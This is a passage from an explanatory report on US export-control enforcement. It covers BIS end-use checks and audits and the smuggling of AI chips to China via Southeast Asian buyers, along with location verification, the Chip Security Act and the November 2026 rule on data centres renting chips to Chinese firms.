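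| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,600 |

The number nearly quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began as BIS introduced its deadlines. The deadlines probably helped, but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that year.

Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in the database months or years later. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million. The descriptions of the goods are blacked out in the public version of the audit.

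The other 76 were overdue for closure. Specialists are supposed to send a favourable result to their supervisor within 10 days of receiving it and an unfavourable one within five. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years. In most of these cases an officer had made the visit, but the specialist had not rated it. As a result, specialists failed to open leads for five verifications and left the Chinese parties in 13 others off the watch list. A licensing officer who received a new application naming one of those parties would have had no warning from the list.

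The database sends no reminders, so supervisors had to open records one by one to find overdue checks. BIS managers learned about the 99 from the auditors. BIS then flagged the buyers in the 23 missed checks for extra scrutiny and took the overdue action on the other 13. BIS does not plan to add reminders because it intends to overhaul its computer systems.

BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations, which were to have supervisors track every verification until it was closed and to report the results to the head of enforcement. It rejected the finding that it had not done enough to enforce controls on China, because the auditors had looked at only one part of its enforcement work. BIS also said it was fixing the last administration's weaknesses, but the audited period began in October 2019, during President Trump's first term.

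### Checks related to Russia and Belarus, 2022 and 2023

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States began refusing licences for a wide range of dual-use exports to Russia and Belarus. Specialists therefore looked mainly for shipments that a company in a third country might pass on to either country. BIS made 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. It rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

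The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who chose the checks. Most gave no indication that they used BIS's guide to selecting risky shipments, and one was not familiar with it. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None had done a risk assessment for their region or kept records of how they chose the checks. They searched spreadsheets of millions of shipments largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack.

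The records of the visits were also poor. The auditors read 157 files and found that 111 lacked shipping documents or other evidence in the database. When asked, specialists found additional documents for 79 of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the trip report. Supervisors sometimes decided the final rating without seeing the photographs or emails that an officer collected. The 157 files included every check with a bad rating but only 25 of the 544 favourable ones. The auditors chose those 25 by judgment rather than at random, so the share of favourable checks with missing evidence may be different.

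Follow-up was weakest for the unverified checks:

| Entry on the watch list | Unverified checks |
|---|---|
| On time | 26 |
| 60 to 180 days after the check closed | 20 |
| 180 to 365 days after | 10 |
| More than a year after | 23 |
| Never | 15 |

BIS said this step should take days. It made 19 of the entries only after the auditors asked about them. BIS put the parties from only eight of the 94 checks on the public Unverified List, and specialists admitted they should have nominated the parties from 19 more. In one of these cases, a company did not answer requests for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to have received the goods. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had no investigative lead.

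The inspector general had reported several of the same faults in 2020. BIS agreed to write standard procedures, but the guides it produced explained only how to enter data. In 2026, BIS accepted four of six new recommendations. It declined to study the cost of automated screening because it was already working on such tools, which satisfied the auditors.

BIS also refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check. It argued that an arbitrary target would push officers to rush their visits, and that the number of checks depends on changing priorities and on where officers can get access. The auditors replied that BIS already sets annual targets for checks. A quota could well lead to hasty visits, but the auditors had asked for an analysis of how many checks would be enough. BIS could do that without imposing a quota. It had 11 export control officers and one analyst posted abroad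 at the time, and without such an analysis it cannot show Congress how many staff it needs there.

### What 174 checks can find

BIS objected when the auditors compared its checks with total exports, because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and many others, such as farm products, pose little security risk. The objection is reasonable, so the calculation below only illustrates how sampling works.

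Suppose that buyers diverted 1 per cent of the 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, or 17,864 shipments. If BIS chose its 174 checks at random and inspectors recognised every diversion they checked, they would find about two on average (174 × 0.01 = 1.74) and miss more than 17,800. The chance that they would find none is 17 per cent (0.99¹⁷⁴).

Suppose that analysts can pick out a high-risk group containing one export in 40, and that half of all diversions are in that group. The group has about 44,700 shipments, of which 8,932, or one in five, are diversions. If BIS made all 174 checks at random within this group, it would find about 35 diversions, 20 times as many as it would find with the same number of random checks across all exports. But inspectors would still find only 0.2 per cent of all diversions, and a diverted shipment in the high-risk group would have about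 one chance in 257 of being checked.

Catching a company diverting one order can matter beyond that shipment, because the company may have received hundreds. BIS can then refuse future licence applications involving the company and warn other exporters. It can do this only if somebody records the result and acts on it, so the missing watch-list entries may have weakened enforcement as much as the missed visits did.

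### Why bad ratings do not measure diversion

BIS told the auditors that almost 20 per cent of its checks related to Russia and Belarus had been "non-favorable", and that this showed the checks were effective. The figure combines unfavourable and unverified ratings, which account for 132 of the 676 checks (19.5 per cent). Unfavourable ratings alone account for 5.6 per cent.

Neither percentage is the share of exports that buyers divert. Specialists choose shipments that look suspicious, so they should find violations at a higher rate than in trade as a whole. In the calculation above, one targeted check in five finds a diversion, although only one export in 100 is diverted. The ratings also don't exactly match diversion. A buyer can get an unfavourable rating for breaking a licence condition even if it kept the goods, or an unverified one because its government was slow to reply, and a favourable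 rating can be wrong.

The share of unfavourable ratings also depends on what specialists choose to check. It rose from 2 of 174 checks in fiscal 2022 to 36 of 502 in fiscal 2023, which could reflect more diversion or better targeting. To estimate the true rate of diversion, BIS would need to choose some checks at random. Two diversions in 174 random checks would suggest a rate between about 0.1 and 4 per cent, which is imprecise but better than any estimate from the current ratings. Random checks would catch fewer violators than targeted ones, so BIS would have reason to do only a few.

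The State Department's figures for arms exports have the same limits. Its inspection programme, Blue Lantern, closed more than 350 cases in fiscal 2025 and found 27 per cent unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In 29 cases, officials had damaging information about the foreign party or thought it unreliable. They could not confirm the order or delivery in 20 cases or the party's existence in nine, and the goods lacked secure storage in five. BIS would rate many of these cases unverified, so the State Department's 27 per cent is more comparable to BIS's 19.5 per cent than to its 5.6 per cent.

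The unfavourable share was 30 per cent in fiscal 2022, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*, and more than a third in 2024. The fall in 2025 does not show that diversion decreased, because the department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to help choose which cases to check. The regional figures are even less reliable. In South and Central Asia the unfavourable share rose from 16.7 to 50 per cent in a year, but only about 16 of the checks begun in 2025 were in that region, so a few cases could have caused most of the change.

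Counts of confirmed violations depend on how many incidents officials investigate. In February 2025, the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents that might have been violations involving weapons the US government itself transfers to other governments, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019 and could not show that it had determined whether most of the known incidents met the legal test for reporting.

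### What a favourable rating proves

The most detailed public study of favourable ratings is GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), which examined the reports of 428 post-shipment checks from fiscal 2000 to 2002 in countries that worried the US government, including China, India and Russia. The checks covered about 6 per cent of the 7,680 licences that Commerce had approved for such countries. That share is far higher than in the 2026 audit of China because GAO counted only licensed exports.

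Officials had rated 82 per cent of the checks favourable, including 62 in which no agent had seen the item, sometimes because the buyer had used it up, built it into another product or moved it elsewhere. In 104 checks, the agents went to the importer's office instead of the end user's, and they rated 57 of these favourable. In January 2003, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal imaging cameras, which can be used to inspect power lines or watch enemy troops. All but one of the cameras were in the field, so the agents accepted the company's account of how it was using them and rated the check favourable. Commerce later agreed that checks like this should not have been rated favourable and said its new procedures would prevent such ratings.

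Agents who saw the goods often could not judge their use. More than three-quarters of the agents who answered a GAO survey had no training in electronics, telecommunications or several other technologies that together accounted for 89 per cent of the checks. Almost every licence came with conditions, such as a ban on military use, but only five of the 25 companies that GAO contacted had a copy of theirs. When GAO asked an Indian company for its conditions, the company produced its sales contract instead. Nine of the 25 said that American officials had not raised the conditions with them.

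People with the right expertise can check some uses. In February 2003 the Commerce and Defense Departments sent engineers to China to inspect a company's chipmaking tools. The engineers had spent a day learning how to tell whether the company was keeping to its licence, and they concluded that it was. Licences for such tools could limit how small the features on the chips were, and a machine's settings and products provide physical evidence of feature size. A ban on military customers is harder to verify, because the same production line can make chips for missiles and for cars. Inspectors also can't tell by looking at a lathe or a computer what it was used for the day before.

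A buyer that knows when inspectors are coming can stop a forbidden job for the day or bring the equipment back. It may also be able to set out fake equipment. In March 2026 American prosecutors alleged that smugglers had used dummy servers to deceive a Commerce Department inspection, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

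Commerce told GAO in 2003 that a check is valid for an item's location and use "at one point in time" and cannot guarantee how the buyer will behave later. This overstates what a check can show about use. A careful visit can establish that a company exists, has premises suited to its stated business and holds an item with the right serial number. That can expose a false address or an invented customer, and a visit to the Soweto hospital in 2003 would have shown that it had no machine for the switches it had supposedly ordered. Officials need other evidence of what the buyer does between visits, such as production records, purchases of materials or an informant.

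### Staff, information and access

GAO's June report, *Export Controls* (2025), shows that BIS made 1,509 end-use checks in fiscal 2023, up from 1,033 in 2013. That 46 per cent increase was slightly less than the 53 per cent rise in the number of licence applications BIS processed over the same period. BIS had increased its enforcement positions from 171 to 247 by 2024, but it had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016. It could not tell GAO how it had used that plan after 2017 because the employees responsible had left.

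The 2004 report found that the results of checks played only a minor part in later licensing decisions. In 2025 GAO found that officials in other departments still had trouble getting information about foreign buyers. BIS keeps its risk reports on these companies on a classified website that few staff at the Defense and Energy Departments can open, and Energy officials did not always know that a report existed. Some officials had recommended refusing a licence just to start the dispute procedure, because BIS shares more information during it.

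GAO also found a problem with licence conditions, which give inspectors something specific to check. Defense Department officials said BIS had removed conditions the departments had agreed on from seven licences. BIS acknowledged doing this in five cases and said the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the sale. Even if BIS was right, the other departments had approved those sales believing the conditions would apply. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations to consult the other departments before removing conditions, give them easier access to information and plan its staffing.

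A February report on firearms, also titled *Export Controls* (GAO, 2025), found that BIS had no dedicated staff for checks in some regions where the risk of diversion was high. The bureau sometimes relied instead on Commerce employees whose main job is to promote American exports. One of these employees might introduce an American manufacturer to a foreign gun dealer and later have to inspect that dealer, knowing that a bad rating could end the sales.

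## AI chips sold for one use and diverted to another

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. Smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of these chips to China despite the restrictions. In the largest known cases, the buyer on the order was a company in Southeast Asia that supposedly wanted the chips for data centres there.

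### What the chip rules assess

Whether a sale needs a licence can depend on the chip's performance, its destination, the buyer's ultimate parent company and the intended use.

An exporter can tell from a data sheet whether export controls cover a chip. The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic performance and network bandwidth (how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips), according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The performance score multiplies the operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800.

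Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic but had slower links between chips. BIS dropped the bandwidth test in October 2023, and Nvidia then made the H20, which has fast links but a low score for processing performance. American software firms had adapted to the 40-bit limit on encryption keys in much the same way.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Treatment for China |
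|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Licence needed since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

Destination is harder to judge, because chips are small and easy to ship onward. In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, partly to stop trade through intermediaries. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not among them. A rule issued in January 2025 would have covered most of the world, with an exemption for approved data-centre companies. To qualify, a company had to show it could verify that its chips had not left the approved country, as rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* explains. BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025.

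The parent test also dates from October 2023. It requires a licence if a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Without it, a Chinese firm could avoid the licence requirement by ordering through an office in Kuala Lumpur. In May 2026, BIS issued a further statement on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms.

A company register often shows who owns a buyer, but ownership isn't the only form of control. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites reports that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money with its Malaysian business as collateral, and that reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office found two employees. Renting out chips in this way was generally legal if neither the owner nor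 its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. A November 2026 rule now deals with data centres that serve Chinese companies.

Export rules also don't normally apply to a sale inside the United States. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies there obtained advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

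The end-use rules apply even to chips that pass the other tests. They cover supercomputers in China and military intelligence, among other uses. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion calculations a second) at 64-bit precision in a space of no more than about 1,180 cubic metres. An H100 can do up to 67 trillion such calculations a second, so roughly 1,500 of them in one hall would qualify. An inspector could identify a supercomputer by counting its chips, but there is no comparable count for military intelligence. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* points out that the chips used for commercial language models are also used in China's military modernisation, which relies on AI to combine battlefield information and choose targets faster.

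### The May 2025 guidance

In May 2025, BIS published guidance that applied the long-standing idea of red flags to data centres. Under the guidance, exporters should be wary of a customer that had never bought advanced chips before the October 2022 controls, or one that won't identify the end user. They should also ask whether the data centre has enough electricity, cooling and space to run the chips ordered.

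The last question is the most useful because a data centre is hard to fake. It needs a building and a power connection, which the landlord and electricity company can confirm. But having a data centre shows only that a customer could use the chips. The customer can still rent them to a user it has not named.

BIS addressed that possibility in a separate policy statement the same month. A seller may need a licence if it knows that a cloud company will use the chips to train AI models for a Chinese party, and that the models will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The requirement therefore depends on what the seller knows about the cloud company's customer and about models that have not yet been trained.

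### Licences for the H200

On 13 January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips case by case, having previously presumed it would refuse them. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, but its performance score is nearly seven times that of the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could purchase just under a million of these chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

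Tang and Tran list the conditions. They differ greatly in how easily anyone can check them:

| Condition | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| The sale does not delay US orders or take factory capacity from US customers | BIS, from order books |
| Total shipments to China stay within 50 per cent of those for US use | BIS, from sales records |
| The chips pass through a US testing laboratory, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff | The laboratory and US customs |
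| The buyer does not resell or re-export the chips | Someone with access to the buyer's premises |
| Nobody uses the chips remotely without authorisation | Someone with access to the buyer's computer logs |

The first three protect American customers and raise revenue. The last two concern end use, and American officials can check them only with cooperation inside China, where BIS has long had trouble arranging even short visits. Tang and Tran add that companies can redirect chips after import, and that China's policy of combining military and civilian industry makes it hard to tell military users from civilian ones.

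A House committee found that the United States had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Some were for companies that the Pentagon lists as backed by the Chinese military. The government already had this information about the buyers and approved the sales anyway, as it had when Commerce licensed bacteria exports to Iraq's trade ministry.

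Few of the H200s seem to have reached mainland China. Grunewald estimated in November that about 40,000 had entered. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) recounts that Reuters found about 600,000 in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. The licence conditions have therefore been little tested in practice so far.

### An order for servers in Thailand

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. One was a co-founder of Super Micro, which buys Nvidia's chips and builds them into servers. The details that follow are allegations.

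A Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald reports that the buyer was OBON, a firm in Bangkok. On paper, Company-1 was the end user. The company was outside China, and its owner apparently was too, so the order passed the tests of destination and parentage.

The order was too large for the buyer. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI computing, estimates it at about 80,000 chips. If each chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the order would need about 104 megawatts (80,000 × 1.3 kilowatts). Grunewald also puts it at over 100 megawatts, and notes that all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. A little-known company would have had to fill a large share of the country's capacity. The indictment states that Company-1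 "did not have the capacity to store or use" what it ordered. As with the switches for the Soweto hospital, a seller could have discovered this by comparing the order with what the buyer could use.

A seller normally has a reason to ask about a buyer, because it can lose its export privileges over a bad sale. But prosecutors say the defendants directed Company-1's orders, which would mean that people connected with the seller were helping to deceive it. A list of red flags is little use if the employee who sees them is part of the scheme, so Super Micro needed a compliance office that could get evidence about the buyer without going through the sales staff.

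Brokers then sent most of the servers on to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025, around the time BIS published its guidance. The dummy servers that smugglers allegedly used to deceive inspectors were part of the same scheme. BIS stopped Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public, according to Epoch AI, so officials already suspected the buyer.

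Grunewald describes a similar case. Financing documents indicate that a company owned by an internet alcohol retailer sold banned Nvidia servers to a firm that distributes drones, and that this firm rents them out in China to the AI developer Moonshot. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, the retailer's company was about as implausible a buyer as one in BIS's list of red flags, in which a small bakery orders lasers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS based on Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data, describes universities as another route for diverted chips.

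Large orders sometimes attract attention. Epoch AI mentions a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company that was big enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch still counts the 2,400 chips in that case among those allegedly smuggled.

### How many chips reached China

In the October 2026 interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. The figure most likely comes from Epoch AI, whose median estimate for those two years is 466,000 chips, with a 90 per cent range from 211,000 to 1.086 million.

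Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling into China. For the first, which looks at chips leaving legitimate trade, Epoch added up indictments and press investigations that together allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips. It reduced this total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and for chips that may never have reached China, then increased it for undetected smuggling. For the second, which looks at the black market in China, Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. It ran both calculations many times with different plausible values to get a range.

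The estimated total depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI estimates that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light, with a median of 25 per cent. If all 157,000 alleged diversions were real, the total would be about 196,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 1.57 million at 10 per cent. Epoch based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

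Other estimates use different periods and units, so they are easy to confuse. Some count chips, and others convert them to the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, because a newer chip may do the work of two or more. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, developed the market-based method that Epoch AI adapted. The ranges below are those in Epoch's comparison:

| Estimate | Period | Unit | Median | 90 per cent range |
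|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | H100 equivalents | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | Chips | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.086 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | H100 equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since the later ones build on CNAS's method or figures. Trade statistics offer a separate check, though only for the route through Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as how they treat goods in transit, but a gap of $3.2 billion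 is hard to explain by bookkeeping differences alone.

### What Nvidia says

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia denies knowingly diverting its technology and has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed.

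Chips can be hard to count even when the seller tries, as Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed show. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had counted every one. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

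If Nvidia is right, Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions overcounts by 50,000 chips, almost a third of the total. Epoch had allowed for this by using a range for Megaspeed that starts at zero. But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the extra warehouses, and a count made months after the first cannot show where the chips were in between.

Huang also had a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He told senators that he did not believe she was a spy and that he had not given her sensitive company information. Senator Elizabeth Warren focused more on the sales. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), she accuses Huang of boosting profits at the expense of national security and asks why the government let him. It is fair to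 question both Huang and the government, because export rules rely on sellers to investigate their best customers, and Megaspeed spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia hardware.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification means checking, after a sale, that a chip is still where the buyer said it would be. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET assessed whether several methods of doing this were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Video calls, mailed-in chips, inventory software and satellite positioning all fell short on security. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria.

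In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply comes back after two milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine cannot answer for it.

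The method is better at confirming that a chip is nearby than at proving that it has gone. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is close. A late reply is only a reason to investigate, because network congestion and indirect routes can also cause delays. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), while participants in Tang and Tran's working group spoke of a few hundred miles for early versions. Either would be accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to show that somebody had moved a server to the next building.

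The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every one. An earlier study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that setting up such a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million, a tiny fraction of a single $2.5 billion order. But someone must still visit the sites that pings flag, and BIS has had trouble following up the bad results it already gets. The CSET team therefore recommends keeping physical inspections as a supplement.

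A chip's correct reply to a location check doesn't show what the chip is being used for, because it arrives just as fast whether the chip is forecasting rain or helping to design a missile. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article's point about use still holds, but its argument that tracking is not feasible at scale is less convincing now that Nvidia has a tool covering 100,000 chips.

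Finding out how a chip is being used requires checking the user. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats this as a separate task from checking the chip's location. A cloud company could examine customers' identities and computing patterns, but Tang and Tran warn that catching a customer who splits a large job among many accounts would require comparing activity across accounts. Most of the customers observed would be ordinary researchers and businesses.

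### The Chip Security Act

No American law required location verification as of 5 December 2026. Members of Congress introduced the main proposal, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, the bill would require exported advanced chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion, as far as practicable. The Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms, including pings, inspections and statements from the company.

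The chip industry's trade association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia has since announced that it will require location checks from certain cloud companies outside the United States, but gave no start date. The announcement makes it hard to argue that the technology does not work. The remaining objections concern cost, security and whether customers will turn to other suppliers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* sets out the industry's objections and the case for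 tracking, which rests partly on BIS's limited resources for enforcement.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that BIS could approve more export sales if it could track where the chips went. The blogger Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill is too weak because it provides for "periodic" inspections. Rehman wants random or short-notice visits, like those nuclear inspectors make, so that companies cannot prepare for them.

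Senators were considering adding the bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Are chips like nuclear material?

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia likening its chip sales to those of jetliners and pickup trucks. Amodei was talking mainly about danger, but for export control it matters more whether inspectors could account for chips as they do for uranium and plutonium.

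In 2024, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the best-known academic case for controlling chips. They argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects that governments can count and withhold, and because very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Buyers in China pay smugglers well above the normal price because the chips are scarce. Reactor fuel and enrichment equipment also come from few suppliers, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group works partly because its members can agree to refuse a buyer.

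Chips should in one respect be easier to account for than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors worry about losing track of 8 kilograms of plutonium, which the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, whereas a developer needs tens of thousands of chips to train a leading AI model, and each has a serial number. If a company has bought 10,000 chips and diverted half of them, an inspector who asks to see ten chosen at random has only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding all ten (0.5¹⁰). But if the company has diverted only 100, the inspector will find all ten about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰) and so miss the diversion. Some Chinese buyers order 200 or 300 chips at a time, so many small diversions could supply one large cluster.

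The comparison is much weaker for detecting how an item is used. Plutonium emits radiation that instruments can detect, and Canadian inspectors could tell from India's reactor fuel in 1968 that its plutonium would suit a weapon. A chip carries no trace of its past calculations. A large data centre can be detected by its heat and electricity demand, but these don't distinguish it from a data centre that streams films.

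Civilian demand is also far larger for AI chips than for nuclear equipment. Companies buy millions of AI chips a year for work in nearly every industry, while the world has a few hundred nuclear power reactors. Nuclear suppliers could insist on international inspection of every plant because there were few plants and their customers' governments accepted it. No equivalent body inspects data centres, and China has shown no sign of inviting such inspections.

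Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raises a different objection, that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Developers find ways to do more with weaker chips, and smaller models become more useful. Chips also become outdated much faster than plutonium-239 decays. American data centres are already retiring H200s, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. Smuggled chips are less valuable for the same reason, since their owners must keep replacing them. Delaying a purchase by two years may therefore achieve more with chips than with plutonium, provided the buyer cannot get comparable chips at home.

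The largest difference between plutonium and AI chips is that a country must possess plutonium to make a bomb from it, while a company can use chips that someone else holds. A company in China can train a model remotely on chips in Malaysia, and a location check would correctly show that the chips had not moved.

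## The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies

A Chinese AI developer that cannot legally buy advanced chips can rent them abroad. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia, for instance, buys the chips, keeps them there and sells time on them over the internet. The developer uploads its program and data and downloads a trained model. Nobody ships a chip to China, so the arrangement generally needed no export licence.

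Such rentals came to light soon after the first chip controls. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a Financial Times report that iFlytek, a Chinese company, could not buy Nvidia's A100 under the October 2022 rules but could still rent it through third parties. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has restricted the supply of chips to data centres that provide such rentals on a large scale.

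### Why renting chips was not an export

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that selling computing capacity through the cloud did not fall under its regulations. It applied the same reasoning to cloud companies' foreign staff in a 2011 opinion and reaffirmed its position in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS similarly did not treat foreigners' remote use of software on American servers as an export, provided they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

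This distinction works well for ordinary software, because a user who never had a copy loses the program when the provider closes the account. It works badly for training AI models, because the tenant keeps the model after the chip rental ends.

Members of Congress have tried to change the law through the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House of Representatives in 2024 and stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. The Senate version has sponsors from both parties, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that it defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

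The bill has not become law, but the November rule does not depend on it, because the rule attaches the licence requirement to the chips. Selling computing time does not itself require a licence, but a company may need one to obtain the chips or to start using them for a Chinese customer.

### How section 744.24 works

The new section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the person doing so knows that a data centre will use them to give a Chinese company a "significant volume" of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. The rule treats companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo the same way. Access can be indirect, so the requirement still applies if the data centre rents to a Singaporean reseller that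 it knows serves a Chinese developer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides applications case by case.

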